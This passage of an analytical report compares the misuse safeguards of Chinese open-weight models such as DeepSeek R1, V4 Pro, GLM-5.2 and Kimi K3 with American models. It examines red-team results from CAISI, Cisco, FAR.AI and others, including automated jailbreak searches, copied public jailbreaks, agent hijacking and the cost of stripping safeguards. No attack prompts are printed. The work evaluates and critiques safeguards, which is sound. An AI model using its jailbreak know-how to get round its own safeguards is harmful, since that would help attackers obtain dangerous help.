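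Amodei discussed biology again in his July 2026 statement but offered no measurements of any Chinese model. Anthropic's September report on GLM-5.3 was about hacking. That month Anthropic also published *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), which covers drone engineering and finding people from fragments of information, and *Threat intelligence report* (2026), which includes biological misuse of Claude.

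Anthropic does not appear to have published a biology score or a refusal count for DeepSeek V4 or Kimi K3. Its latest figures for a Chinese model are therefore for DeepSeek's R1-0528, from May 2025, which it considered too weak in biology to matter much. In the same month, Anthropic decided it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 could give serious help with biological weapons. R1-0528 was at least seven months behind Claude on most of the biodefence tests. If that lag stayed between seven months and a year, a Chinese model would have reached Opus 4's level in biology by mid-2026.

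## The US government's evaluations of DeepSeek and GLM

CAISI does not sell AI models, so its tests are a more independent check on DeepSeek than Anthropic's 24 questions. But it is part of a government that wants American companies to win, and both supporters and critics have taken that into account when interpreting its results.

### An evaluator with a national mission

President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to study leading Chinese models and publish its findings. NIST lists related duties for CAISI, such as assessing the capabilities of "U.S. and adversary AI systems", the adoption of foreign AI, and possible security flaws or foreign influence in adversaries' systems. CAISI is the AI industry's main contact in government for testing. It develops its methods with other agencies, including the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence services.

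NIST also gives CAISI the job of protecting American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and helping ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. These duties give CAISI an interest in American models coming out ahead. That is a good reason to check which models it compared and how it set them up, though it doesn't make any particular figure wrong.

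CAISI published at least five evaluations of Chinese models between September 2025 and July 2026. Three of them include results on misuse safeguards:

| Published | Models | Results on misuse safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Answers to malicious requests under a jailbreak |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | None |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | None |
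| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Malicious cyber requests, exploit building, sensitive biology questions |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | One observation made during capability tests |

CAISI reported on the capability, political censorship and adoption of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, and on the capability and cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Neither page provides evidence about the model's safeguards, but CAISI tested DeepSeek V4's safeguards two months later to compare them with GLM-5.2's.

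### 94% against 8%

In its first evaluation, CAISI compared the three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Of the American models, only gpt-oss has downloadable weights. The misuse test combined a well-known jailbreaking technique with overtly malicious requests in areas including harmful biology, hacking and cybercrime. NIST announced that R1-0528 responded to 94% of the requests, and the American reference models to 8%. It called R1-0528 DeepSeek's most secure model, so R1 and V3.1 presumably did no better.

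According to CAISI's full report, DeepSeek's models helped with most of the malicious requests, while the American models, including gpt-oss, did not. In a separate test of agent hijacking, agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's instructions as agents running on leading American models.

NIST's announcement gave the two misuse percentages but not the number of requests. The gap is so wide that the number hardly matters. Even with only 30 requests, the 95% interval would be about 79% to 98% for a model that answered 28 of them and about 2% to 21% for a model that answered two.

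TechRepublic reported slightly different figures, with DeepSeek's models giving detailed answers about phishing, malware and other restricted subjects in 95 to 100% of tests and American models complying in 5 to 12%. R1-0528's 94% is just below DeepSeek's range, perhaps because TechRepublic's figures covered only some of the subjects or were based on a stricter definition of an answer. The gap between DeepSeek's models and American ones is about as large in either set of figures.

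The American models did much better in CAISI's test than Claude did in Anthropic's, where two Claude 4 models answered about half of the biological weapons questions with no jailbreak reported. This is probably because CAISI's requests were openly malicious, while Anthropic's may not all have been. R1-0528 did badly on both tests, so its weakness did not depend on one tester's choice of questions.

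System-level filters may also have lowered the American figure. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of GPT-5 and Opus 4 private, so CAISI must have reached those models through an online service, and Anthropic's biological filters may have been running on Opus 4. TechRepublic wrote that CAISI had assessed the models on locally run weights, but that can be true only of DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss. The gpt-oss result is better evidence about training, because a downloaded copy comes without filters.

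The results also soon became dated. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*, DeepSeek released a newer model, V3.2, in the same week, and CAISI had not tested it. No evaluator could have tested it in time, but the 94% figure applies to a model from May 2025.

### The charge of propaganda

MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* said the Trump administration had ordered the comparison. Lutnick presented it as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and thanked the president for making it possible. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quoted one reaction saying the evaluation "confirms what people have long warned", including that Chinese models are easier to subvert.

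In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford called the evaluation a "political hit piece disguised as science". Hartford makes open models with few or no refusals, such as Dolphin, and thinks AI should serve its users rather than corporations or governments. He argued that the administration wanted to discourage people from using Chinese models because DeepSeek had threatened the business of American companies that sell access to AI.

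He spent much of his essay defending DeepSeek against a charge that NIST did not make in its announcement. He stressed that CAISI had found no spyware or hidden backdoors in the weights, and invited readers to run a model locally and confirm that it sends no data anywhere. He also accused NIST of blurring the difference between using DeepSeek's own service, which sends a user's data to China, and running a downloaded copy, which does not. That distinction matters for privacy, but running a copy locally does not prevent jailbreaks.

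Hartford accepted that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak than American models with heavy safety training. He attributed this to DeepSeek spending less on such training, which may well be right but doesn't make the models any harder for an attacker to jailbreak. TechRepublic reported that Huawei and Zhejiang University had produced a version of R1 which, according to Huawei, blocks nearly all common threats. If that is accurate, a Chinese developer could achieve better refusals.

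Hartford's criticism of the choice of models was stronger. He asked why CAISI had left out Llama, Mistral and Falcon, three families of open models from outside China, and suspected that they would have shown a weakness common to open models. CAISI did include one American open model, gpt-oss, which resisted jailbreaking better than DeepSeek's models. Hartford called the larger version of gpt-oss "hilariously easy to jailbreak", which could be true for someone with his experience even if the model resisted the technique that CAISI used. Still, results for one company's model are weak evidence about American open models in general.

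He also wanted comparisons with early American models, such as GPT-3 from 2020. These might have shown that DeepSeek was going through a stage American developers had already been through, but they would not have helped anyone choosing between the models available in 2025.

Another complaint, that CAISI used secret tests nobody could reproduce, was true of only part of the evaluation. Tom's Hardware listed public tests that CAISI used for software engineering, general knowledge and mathematics, as well as AgentDojo, a public framework for testing resistance to hijacking. CAISI wrote other tests itself, including one for Chinese censorship, for which no standard test existed.

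Lutnick's statement supports Hartford's view of the politics. He went well beyond the measurements when he concluded that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. But CAISI's later publications suggest that it doesn't only publish bad news about China. In September 2025 it had counted cost among DeepSeek's weaknesses, but in May 2026 it reported that V4 Pro was cheaper to use than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. It also said it had committed to its set of benchmarks beforehand rather than choosing them by their results. Two months later it published partly favourable findings on GLM-5.2's safeguards.

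### GLM-5.2 and the importance of wording

The GLM-5.2 assessment is CAISI's most detailed public account of misuse safeguards in a Chinese model. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three versions of Anthropic's Opus, and with DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6.

GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious cyber requests, both when CAISI asked directly and when it used whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on the model. Each request was a single message asking for attack ideas, malicious code, sabotage or ways round common defences. The result is not directly comparable with R1-0528's far worse 94% in the 2025 test, which used a different developer's model and different requests, including some on biology. CAISI concludes only that GLM-5.2 appears potentially more robust to jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it evaluated.

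CAISI's AI grader counted only "fully compliant" replies, so a partly helpful reply would not have raised the score. CAISI's keyword counts could catch such replies, but the counts tended to fall when CAISI used the best jailbreak. CAISI did not explain why, but a jailbreak can add strange instructions to a request, and a model that follows them may do the actual task worse. An attacker who got past GLM-5.2's refusals this way might have received a worse answer than a plain request would have produced.

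Choosing the best of 30 jailbreaks can make a model look weaker than it is, because some jailbreaks do well by luck in a small test. If each jailbreak really worked on 10% of requests and their results were independent, the best of the 30 would score about 22% on average in a test with 30 requests. In its hijacking tests, CAISI avoided this by choosing the strongest attack on one set of tasks and measuring its success on another. It did not mention doing this for the malicious requests. If it used the same 30 requests to choose the jailbreak and to score it, GLM-5.2's refusals were probably somewhat more reliable than the score suggests.

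The result was very different on the exploit-building tasks, where GLM-5.2 never refused. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in other software. CAISI used ten tasks from ExploitBench, a public benchmark about V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. In each task, the model works as an agent on a version of V8 with a known flaw and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. CAISI counted how many messages the model completed, out of a maximum of 300, before it refused or a filter blocked it.

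If we treat the tasks as a random sample, zero refusals in only ten tasks is compatible with an underlying refusal rate of up to about 28%. The tasks also all concern one piece of software. But a model that refused such work half the time would have been very unlikely to accept all ten.

GLM-5.2 therefore refused requests with a stated criminal purpose but accepted exploit work without one. CAISI concluded that its safeguards do not fully prevent help with offensive hacking "in the absence of overtly malicious framing". This is a serious limitation, but it isn't clearly a mistake by Z.ai. Security researchers build exploits to find out how dangerous a flaw is, and a model that always refused would be useless to them. A company that hosts a model can verify its customers and limit exploit help to known researchers, but a developer that publishes the weights has to choose one behaviour for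 everyone.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions at a "much higher rate" than the American models and in more detail, but it answered fewer of them than the other Chinese models. Jailbreaks often made its replies less detailed, as they did with the cyber requests.

GLM-5.2 may have refused more of the cyber requests because they stated a harmful purpose, rather than because Z.ai trained it more carefully on hacking than on biology. CAISI called the biology questions only "sensitive", so they may not have stated such a purpose. GLM-5.2 might refuse far more of them if the person asking said they wanted to hurt someone. As with Anthropic's 24 questions, it is hard to say how many of the answers should count as failures.

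### A comparison with filters on one side

CAISI tested the American models with their system-level safeguards on and the Chinese models without any. It therefore compared the two options an attacker could use, an American company's service and a private copy of a Chinese model.

The comparison may even make the American services look weaker than they are. Trying 30 jailbreaks on 30 requests takes 900 attempts. OpenAI or Anthropic might close the account of a user who sent that many malicious prompts long before the user found the best jailbreak, but nobody can cut off a person running GLM-5.2 at home.

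The comparison is less useful for people who use GLM-5.2 through a service with filters, or who add their own. Although Hartford criticizes CAISI, he advises anyone who builds a product on an open model to add a filter rather than rely on the model's refusals.

CAISI's comparison also can't show whose refusal training is better, though CAISI could have tested this. For its capability tests, it had access to versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with system-level safeguards disabled and trained refusals still active. Giving those versions the same malicious requests and biology questions would have shown how much protection training alone provides. CAISI could also have compared all the models behind the same filter.

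In CAISI's capability tests, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored nearly twice as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench with their filters off, so their trained refusals can't have stopped them on most tasks. CAISI said it disabled the filters partly to reduce refusals, which suggests that the filters would otherwise have caused some. Much of the American developers' protection against exploit building therefore probably comes from filters, and GLM-5.2's willingness to build exploits may be fairly normal for a capable model without them.

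There is less evidence on biology. In Anthropic's 2025 test, Claude Sonnet 4 almost certainly ran without biological filters, so training probably accounted for some of the gap between it and R1-0528. Filters may matter more under jailbreaks, which Anthropic says defeat most models' trained refusals.

CAISI ran all the Chinese models without filters, so comparisons among them do not have this problem. GLM-5.2 answered fewer biology questions than DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, and that difference came from the models themselves. This is good evidence that Chinese developers differ in how well they train refusals, and that results for DeepSeek should not be generalized to all Chinese models.

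Small technical choices can also affect refusals. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in a compressed format that Z.ai also seems to use for its customers. It checked that the model still matched Z.ai's published scores in science and mathematics, but it did not report a similar check for refusals, for which Z.ai had published no scores.

### Private questions, public jailbreaks

Hartford's complaint about secret tests applies more strongly to the GLM-5.2 assessment than to the evaluation he criticised. CAISI kept the cyber requests and the biology questions private, and did not say how many biology questions it used. Outsiders can't check whether the questions were dangerous, or whether the AI grader marked the replies sensibly. The exploit tasks are easier to check because ExploitBench is public.

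But publishing the questions would let developers train their models to pass the test, as Clark had warned about public tests. CAISI saw a similar problem with capability scores in May 2026. On benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models from two months earlier, but on CAISI's tests, some of them private, it was closer to a model from eight months earlier. A sensible compromise would be to let a few trusted outside laboratories see the questions and repeat the test. CAISI could also publish the number of questions, the marking rules and a few harmless examples without revealing much of the test.

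CAISI's misuse tests used private questions but only public jailbreaks, so they may understate how often a determined attacker could get past GLM-5.2's refusals. CAISI had a better method available. In its hijacking tests on the same models, an automated system searched for attacks tailored to each one. GLM-5.2 resisted all the public hijacking attacks, but tailored attacks succeeded against it in fewer attempts than against the closed American models. CAISI did not report a similar search for tailored jailbreaks.

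CAISI knows that fixed lists of attacks have this weakness. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model, though some models were hijacked far more often than others. Attacks that worked on the stronger models also tended to work on the weaker ones, but the reverse was less often true. Because the contest was about hijacking, its figures are weak evidence about jailbreaks. But it suggests that a model that resists every attack on a public list may still fail against people who keep inventing new ones.

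For an open-weight model, an even bigger gap in the test is that users can alter the weights, which is the reason for CAISI's "lower bound" caveat. NIST also acknowledged this in its summary. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party later estimated that stripping the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model would cost a few thousand dollars of computing. If that is right, the safeguards behind GLM-5.2's good score on malicious cyber requests are a real obstacle for a casual user, but a criminal group could remove them at little expense.

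CAISI did not score accuracy in the biology test, so the test shows that GLM-5.2 discusses sensitive biology more freely than the American models, but not that it gives more useful help with a biological weapon.

### Kimi K3 and newer models

CAISI's latest published finding on a Chinese model's safeguards appears to be about Kimi K3. On 23 July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI reported that K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploit development or offensive cyber operations during their tests. The tests included ExploitBench and a simulated attack on a small company network, which K3 completed once in ten attempts.

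CAISI and UK AISI observed this during capability tests, not a dedicated test of safeguards. They reported no refusal rates and no results for jailbreaks or biology questions. They also ran the closed American models with system-level safeguards disabled, so their results cannot show whether the public versions of those models would have refused the same work. The finding matches GLM-5.2's behaviour on exploit tasks, but it does not show how K3 would respond to an openly criminal request.

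It is also unclear which safeguards K3 had when it was tested. The two institutes published their assessment four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights, and said the way K3 was hosted had limited them to a selection of tests. If they used Moonshot's own service, the finding covers any filters Moonshot was running as well as the model's training, but if they received a copy without filters, it covers only the training.

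In November, the two House committees wrote that NIST had identified Z.ai's model as the most capable open-weight model for cyber work so far. But CAISI does not appear to have published safeguard results for GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, although both are much more capable at hacking than the models it tested in July.

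## Red-team tests by security firms and research groups

Private testers work faster than CAISI. Several security firms had red-teamed R1 within two weeks of its release, attacking it to find its weaknesses before someone hostile did. People still quote their figures, although DeepSeek has replaced the model several times. FAR.AI, the research organisation that removed the safeguards from a smaller version of R1, has tested the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

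### Fifty out of fifty

The best-known result comes from Cisco, the network equipment company, which had acquired the AI security firm Robust Intelligence. Its team and University of Pennsylvania researchers randomly picked 50 requests from HarmBench, a public list of 400 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime and misinformation. A program then searched for a jailbreak that would make R1 answer each request, and succeeded for all 50. The assessment cost less than $50.

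Cisco counted a success if the program found any jailbreak that worked, so the 100% success rate means that an attacker who kept trying always succeeded, not that R1 answered every harmful request a user typed. Fortune (2025) obscured this distinction by reporting that the researchers had used 50 common jailbreak prompts. The 50 prompts were the harmful requests, and the program supplied the jailbreaks.

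Cisco ran the same test on other models. SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI's o1 complied with 26% of the requests and the others with 36% to 96%. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an American open-weight model, had the highest rate. The last column below gives 95% Wilson intervals, as before.

| Model | Requests jailbroken | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 50 of 50 | 100% | 93% to 100% |
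| Llama 3.1 405B | 48 of 50 | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| GPT-4o | 43 of 50 | 86% | 74% to 93% |
| o1-preview | 13 of 50 | 26% | 16% to 40% |

A model that complies with all 50 harmful requests in a test may still have a true compliance rate below 100%. A model with a true rate of 94% would produce the same result in about one test in 22.

R1 blocked none of the 50 requests, while Llama blocked two, GPT-4o seven and o1-preview 37. Assuming that every model got the same requests, we can run the paired test that we could not run on Anthropic's totals, because every difference between R1 and another model counts against R1. If two models were equally easy to jailbreak, two differences would both fall on the same side half the time, and seven would do so about 1.6% of the time. Chance cannot plausibly explain 37 differences on the same side. Cisco therefore showed that R1 was far easier to jailbreak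 than o1-preview and probably easier than GPT-4o, but not that it was easier than Llama.

Cisco also broke the results down by topic, but the breakdown is weak evidence that R1, Llama and GPT-4o had equally bad safeguards against chemical and biological requests. Some people have concluded from it that the three models did equally badly on these requests, which is consistent with the totals, since all the requests that Llama and GPT-4o resisted could have been about other topics. However, HarmBench has seven categories, so a random sample of 50 requests contains only about seven from each on average. A model that complied with all seven could have a true compliance rate as low as 65%.

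Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's low-cost training methods, including the training that taught R1 to reason, might have damaged its safeguards. Cisco's test could not show this, and o1-preview, the other reasoning model tested, resisted the attacks best. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an academic study that also got harmful answers from R1, attributes them more simply to a lack of extensive safety training.

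### Tests of smaller models with R1's name

R1 is too large for most people's computers, so DeepSeek also released small distilled versions, which it made by training existing Llama and Qwen models on R1's output. Some of the "DeepSeek" results from early 2025 come from tests of these versions.

Bachwani (2025), in *DeepSeek Failed Over Half of the Jailbreak Tests by Qualys TotalAI*, reported that the security firm Qualys jailbroke an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in 58% of 885 attempts. The model was built on Meta's Llama, so it is unclear how much of the weakness came from DeepSeek. Qualys also asked the model 891 questions without jailbreaks and judged that it failed 61% of them. The questions covered 16 categories, including factual errors, legal information and users' overreliance on the model, so the 61% doesn't measure misuse alone.

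Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, also tested a distilled version. In *Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek*, it described "high" success rates for three kinds of multi-message jailbreak but gave no figure. The team noticed that the model's first replies were often too general to be useful and that follow-up questions brought out the detail, so a test that grades only the first reply may miss some failures. DeepSeek can run the filter it built for R1 when it hosts the model itself, so its web version could respond differently, although the team saw no reason to expect this of web-hosted versions.

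Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) at Queen's University in Canada ran HarmBench on five distilled DeepSeek models for *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*. The models gave harmful answers to between 34% and 42% of direct requests, compared with about 10% for GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. GPT-4 Turbo also did better under most of the attacks, but under the most effective one tried on both families, it gave harmful answers 58% of the time, compared with 53% for the largest distilled model.

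The researchers also found that the distilled models blocked jailbreaks about chemistry and biology better than the GPT models did. Anthropic's results for R1-0528 would suggest the opposite, though the distilled models were much smaller. The finding is also hard to reconcile with a case study in the same paper, in which a DeepSeek model produced a detailed plan for a chemical synthesis, unless the researchers had put that request in another category.

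### Why the rates for R1 differ

Other firms tested R1 itself and got lower figures than Cisco. In Enkrypt AI's *Red Teaming Report* (2025), R1's safeguards failed in 45% of tests for harmful content such as criminal planning, 78% of tests for malicious or insecure code, and 13% of tests for information related to weapons of mass destruction. Protect AI's *Assessing the Security of 4 Popular AI Reasoning Models* reported that more than 70% of attacks on R1 succeeded in several attack categories, and rated the model high risk. It rated a small Qwen3 model medium risk, and o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet low risk.

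| Tester | Model | Test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | R1 | HarmBench, automated search for a jailbreak | 100% |
| Enkrypt AI | R1 | Harmful content | 45% |
| Enkrypt AI | R1 | Weapons-related information | 13% |
| Protect AI | R1 | Library of attacks | Over 70% in several categories |
| Bachwani | Distilled, 8 billion parameters | 18 types of jailbreak | 58% |
| Wu and colleagues | Distilled, 1.5 to 32 billion parameters | HarmBench, direct requests | 34% to 42% |

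The testers measured different things, so their rates can range from 13% to 100% without contradicting each other. Cisco's program could keep searching until an attack worked. A tester who averages the results of a fixed set of attacks will get a lower rate from the same model, because the average includes the failed attacks.

The results also depend on how replies are graded. Cisco looked mainly for replies that did not refuse, and people then checked the jailbreaks. Wu and colleagues used HarmBench's classifiers, which check whether the model actually reproduced the text when a request asks for copyrighted material. All but the smallest of the distilled models scored zero on these requests. They may have refused, but a small model may also be unable to recall the text, and both count as resistance under this method.

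Testers of a reasoning model must also decide whether to grade its written reasoning or only its final answers. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that R1's reasoning was a greater safety concern than its final answers. Tests that grade only the final answers will therefore understate the risk when users can also read the reasoning.

The requests may explain Enkrypt AI's low rate for weapons. The firm's example of a successful attack was an explanation of how a chemical weapon damages DNA, which is toxicology rather than instructions for making one. Its example of malicious code was a routine that keeps a program in memory under DOS, a 1980s operating system, as many harmless programs did. If the other tests were similar, the 13% and the 78% are both poor measures of dangerous help.

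Results can also depend on who hosts the model. Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, compared K3 on Moonshot's own service, with the company's filter on, and on another company's servers without a filter. However, he had the model's reasoning switched on only in the first setup, so he can't attribute a difference in results to the filter alone.

### The firms had something to sell

Almost all these firms sell protection for AI systems. Cisco recommended that businesses buy third-party guardrails and said its method resembled the one in its own product. Bachwani described Qualys's newly launched AI security platform before giving any results, and the page ends with an offer of a free trial. SplxAI, which judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 not ready for safe deployment, invited readers to order a test of their own model.

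Security firms gain little from announcing that a popular model resisted their attacks, so some may have run tests that went well for DeepSeek and never published them. Their commercial interest also shows in how they present the results they do publish. Enkrypt AI (2025) headlined a press release with the finding that R1 was 11 times as likely as OpenAI's o1 to produce harmful content. The full report also gives the ratio to GPT-4o, which is 2.5. Given R1's rate of 45%, these ratios imply rates of about 4% for o1 and 18% for GPT-4o. For malicious or insecure code, GPT-4o's implied rate is about 62%, not far below R1's 78%.

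This is a bias towards finding every model unsafe, not Chinese models in particular. In May 2026, Cisco published *Proprietary Problems*, a study of closed models by Conley and Chang (2026), with a subtitle about how these models "collapse" when an attacker persists. They found that the ranking of models changed depending on whether the attacker sent one message or several, and concluded that success rates from single messages may not be enough to base security decisions on. Most of the early figures for R1 also come from single messages, so they may not be enough either.

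The security firms' main claim, that R1 is easy to jailbreak, still holds. DeepSeek found the same, as did testers that don't sell security products. One of these, CAISI, measured a 94% jailbreak success rate for R1-0528.

### Chinese evaluators and DeepSeek's own results

Several tests of DeepSeek's models come from testers in China, who had no national interest in making the models look bad. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (Ying, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is mainly the work of researchers at Beihang University in Beijing and a laboratory of the Chinese security company 360. They wrote 3,100 test cases in Chinese and English, based on a Chinese standard for generative AI services. Two AI models graded the replies, and people checked all of R1's and V3's replies to jailbreaks and a sample of the rest.

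V3 is the model from which DeepSeek built R1. These are the average rates of unsafe answers to direct requests, across the four categories that Ying and colleagues could score:

| Model | Requests in Chinese | Requests in English |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 22% | 62% |
| V3 | 9% | 13% |

Ying and colleagues reported an average gap of 21.7 percentage points between English and Chinese. Nearly all of it comes from R1, which had a gap of about 40 points, compared with under four for V3. R1's refusals apparently worked much better in Chinese, so an American tester who used only English would have seen the weaker results.

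The Chinese standard defines harm somewhat differently than an American tester would. One category, violations of "core socialist values", includes subversion and separatism as well as promoting terrorism and violence. R1 gave unsafe answers to 15% of these requests in Chinese and 59.5% in English. Clark had suggested to Congress that loyalty to Communist Party doctrine was the main safeguard in Chinese models. If so, that safeguard was not very reliable in English.

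When jailbroken, V3 gave unsafe answers 95% to 100% of the time in many categories, while R1 typically did so 80% to 95% of the time. On direct requests, R1 had been the less safe model. The step from V3 to R1 therefore seems to have weakened direct refusals but slightly improved resistance to jailbreaks, which doesn't fit the simple claim that reasoning training destroys safeguards.

Ying and colleagues also tested five models from other Chinese developers. Alibaba's Qwen-Max gave unsafe answers to only 3.6% of direct requests, and only 1.9% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against Tencent's Hunyuan. QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model also from Alibaba, did worst of the five on both tests. However, Qwen-Max and Hunyuan ran on their developers' own services, where filters may have improved their results.

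FlagEval, an evaluation project of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, tested later DeepSeek models. Its researchers gave each model 120 harmful requests directly and then tried 96 jailbreaks (*FlagEval Findings Report*, 2025).

| Model | Direct requests | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| V3-0324 (March 2025) | 30.8% | 66.7% |
| R1-0528 | 30.0% | 39.6% |
| V3.1 | 28.3% | 34.4% |

The other two models resisted this set of jailbreaks better than the first, while direct refusals hardly changed. R1-0528 and V3.1 differ by about five attempts under jailbreaks, which is too small to be good evidence that one resists them better.

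CAISI's figure for R1-0528 was 94%, more than twice FlagEval's 39.6%. With 96 jailbreaks, chance can't explain a difference that large. CAISI used a single technique, which may have suited the model better than the attacks FlagEval filtered from a larger pool. An attacker can choose whichever technique works, so the higher figure is the better guide to what a persistent attacker would achieve.

DeepSeek published its own safety results for R1 in its 2025 *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1*. R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of direct requests, close to the rate Ying and colleagues found in Chinese. It refused outright only 5.6% of the time, and DeepSeek judged most of the other answers safe. It is therefore risky to compare a test that counts refusals, such as Anthropic's 24 questions, with one that counts unsafe answers. Under jailbreaks, R1's rate of unsafe answers rose to 85.9% and its rate of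 outright refusals fell to 1.9%.

DeepSeek's jailbreak result is lower than Cisco's but within the range that Ying and colleagues found for R1. The company did not dispute that open models do worse than closed ones, but blamed the lack of a "risk control system" around locally run copies. That is part of the reason, but R1's 25.2% on direct requests shows that the model's own training also needed much improvement.

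### What FAR.AI found in 2026

By 2026, DeepSeek seemed to have fixed the simplest problem, its models' compliance with direct harmful requests. In *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro refused every direct request about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism.

Then the FAR.AI researchers tried three jailbreaks, none of which required expertise in machine learning:

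| Jailbreak | Attacker's time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from social media | About 15 minutes | 100% |
| Newly written | About 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Newly written, using more control over the conversation | About 150 minutes | 99.6% |

No domain had a success rate below 98%. FAR.AI did not give the number of requests. If the 99.6% rate comes from a simple count, there were more than 220, so the sample was probably several times as large as Cisco's.

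The most informative result is that a copied jailbreak, posted publicly for the previous model, DeepSeek V3.2, worked on V4 Pro without any changes. Struppek and colleagues tested V4 Pro through DeepSeek's official service, where the company could have blocked a publicly known text with a filter like the one it built for R1. Either DeepSeek did not apply such a filter to this traffic, or the filter failed.

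The researchers also tested whether the jailbreaks made V4 Pro less useful, and found that it kept nearly all its ability on biology, chemistry and coding tasks. Those results don't show that the model gives correct instructions for an attack, and the researchers did not claim to have verified that. CAISI found that jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's replies less detailed, so an attacker can't count on every model staying as useful after a jailbreak.

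Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found the same pattern in Kimi K3.1 Pro, which complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests but up to 99.4% when they used one short text, unchanged for every request. The attack worked in every domain they tested. They published the results in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* on 9 November, four days after the release of the weights was reported.

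Moonshot reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) also reported. A jailbreak can't restore the ability Moonshot removed, but it does give an attacker access to the considerable ability that remained.

Some of these attacks require control over parts of the conversation that a host can lock. A company that sells access to V4 Pro or K3.1 Pro could make these attacks harder by locking those parts, as well as by filtering. Someone who self-hosts either model always controls those parts.

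### Better refusals, the same jailbreaks

The clearest change since R1 in 2025 is in how models respond to direct harmful requests. DeepSeek reported that 25.2% of R1's answers were unsafe, and FlagEval reported 30% for R1-0528. FAR.AI reported 0% for V4 Pro and 0.3% for K3.1 Pro. GLM-5.2 also refused most of CAISI's openly malicious cyber requests, so three Chinese developers now seem to train their models to recognise obvious requests for serious harm.

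However, some of the improvement may come from the choice of topics. FAR.AI asked about the most extreme kinds of harm, which are the easiest to recognise. In FlagEval's test, R1-0528's rate on direct requests ranged from 0% to 75% across categories of 20 requests each. Testing only its best categories would have made this 2025 model look nearly perfect too. Nobody appears to have tested R1 and the 2026 models on the same requests, which would show how much changed.

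Resistance to determined users has not improved in the same way. Cisco jailbroke R1 on every request in January 2025, and FAR.AI did almost as well against V4 Pro in May 2026 and K3.1 Pro that November. GLM-5.2 is a partial exception. It held up well against 30 public jailbreaks, but CAISI did not look for jailbreaks designed for it.

Better direct refusals still stop people who ask on impulse and give up at the first refusal. But V4 Pro's refusals would delay a slightly more serious attacker by about 15 minutes, and once someone posts a working jailbreak, other people need even less skill.

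FAR.AI has also tested closed American models, and the results varied widely even among these. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For xAI's Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to get harmful information in every domain, and $24 was enough for hacking alone. Jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would probably cost more than $14,000.

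FAR.AI used an automated toolkit for these estimates, so they are not directly comparable with the minutes it reported for V4 Pro. It also held some attacks back and warned that an expert would find more jailbreaks. But all three V4 Pro jailbreaks would easily have passed the three-quarters mark. On this evidence, V4 Pro belongs with Grok and Gemini rather than with the two best American models.

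FAR.AI says the gap can be fixed, because other developers already use the defences that the weak models lack. xAI and Google can add filters and monitors to their services at any time, but DeepSeek and Moonshot can't add them to downloaded copies of their models.

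## Whether the weakness is Chinese or common to open models

FAR.AI's figures put DeepSeek V4 Pro in the same class as two closed American models, so weak safeguards are not limited to Chinese developers. Testers keep finding a gap, for which three explanations are common. Clark pointed to Chinese developers. Hartford thought the cause was that DeepSeek had spent less on safety training than its American rivals. DeepSeek blamed the lack of filters and monitors around downloaded copies.

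If the country matters most, Chinese open-weight models should do worse than American and European ones, and about equally badly. If safety training matters most, results should vary between developers, both inside and outside China. If the lack of filters matters most, open-weight models from anywhere should do worse than closed services, and a Chinese model should do much better with a filter added. All of these explanations can be partly true. Most of the well-known results can't be used to tell them apart, because they compare a Chinese open-weight model with a closed American one, so the country, the training and the filters all differ at once.

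### Eight open models in one test

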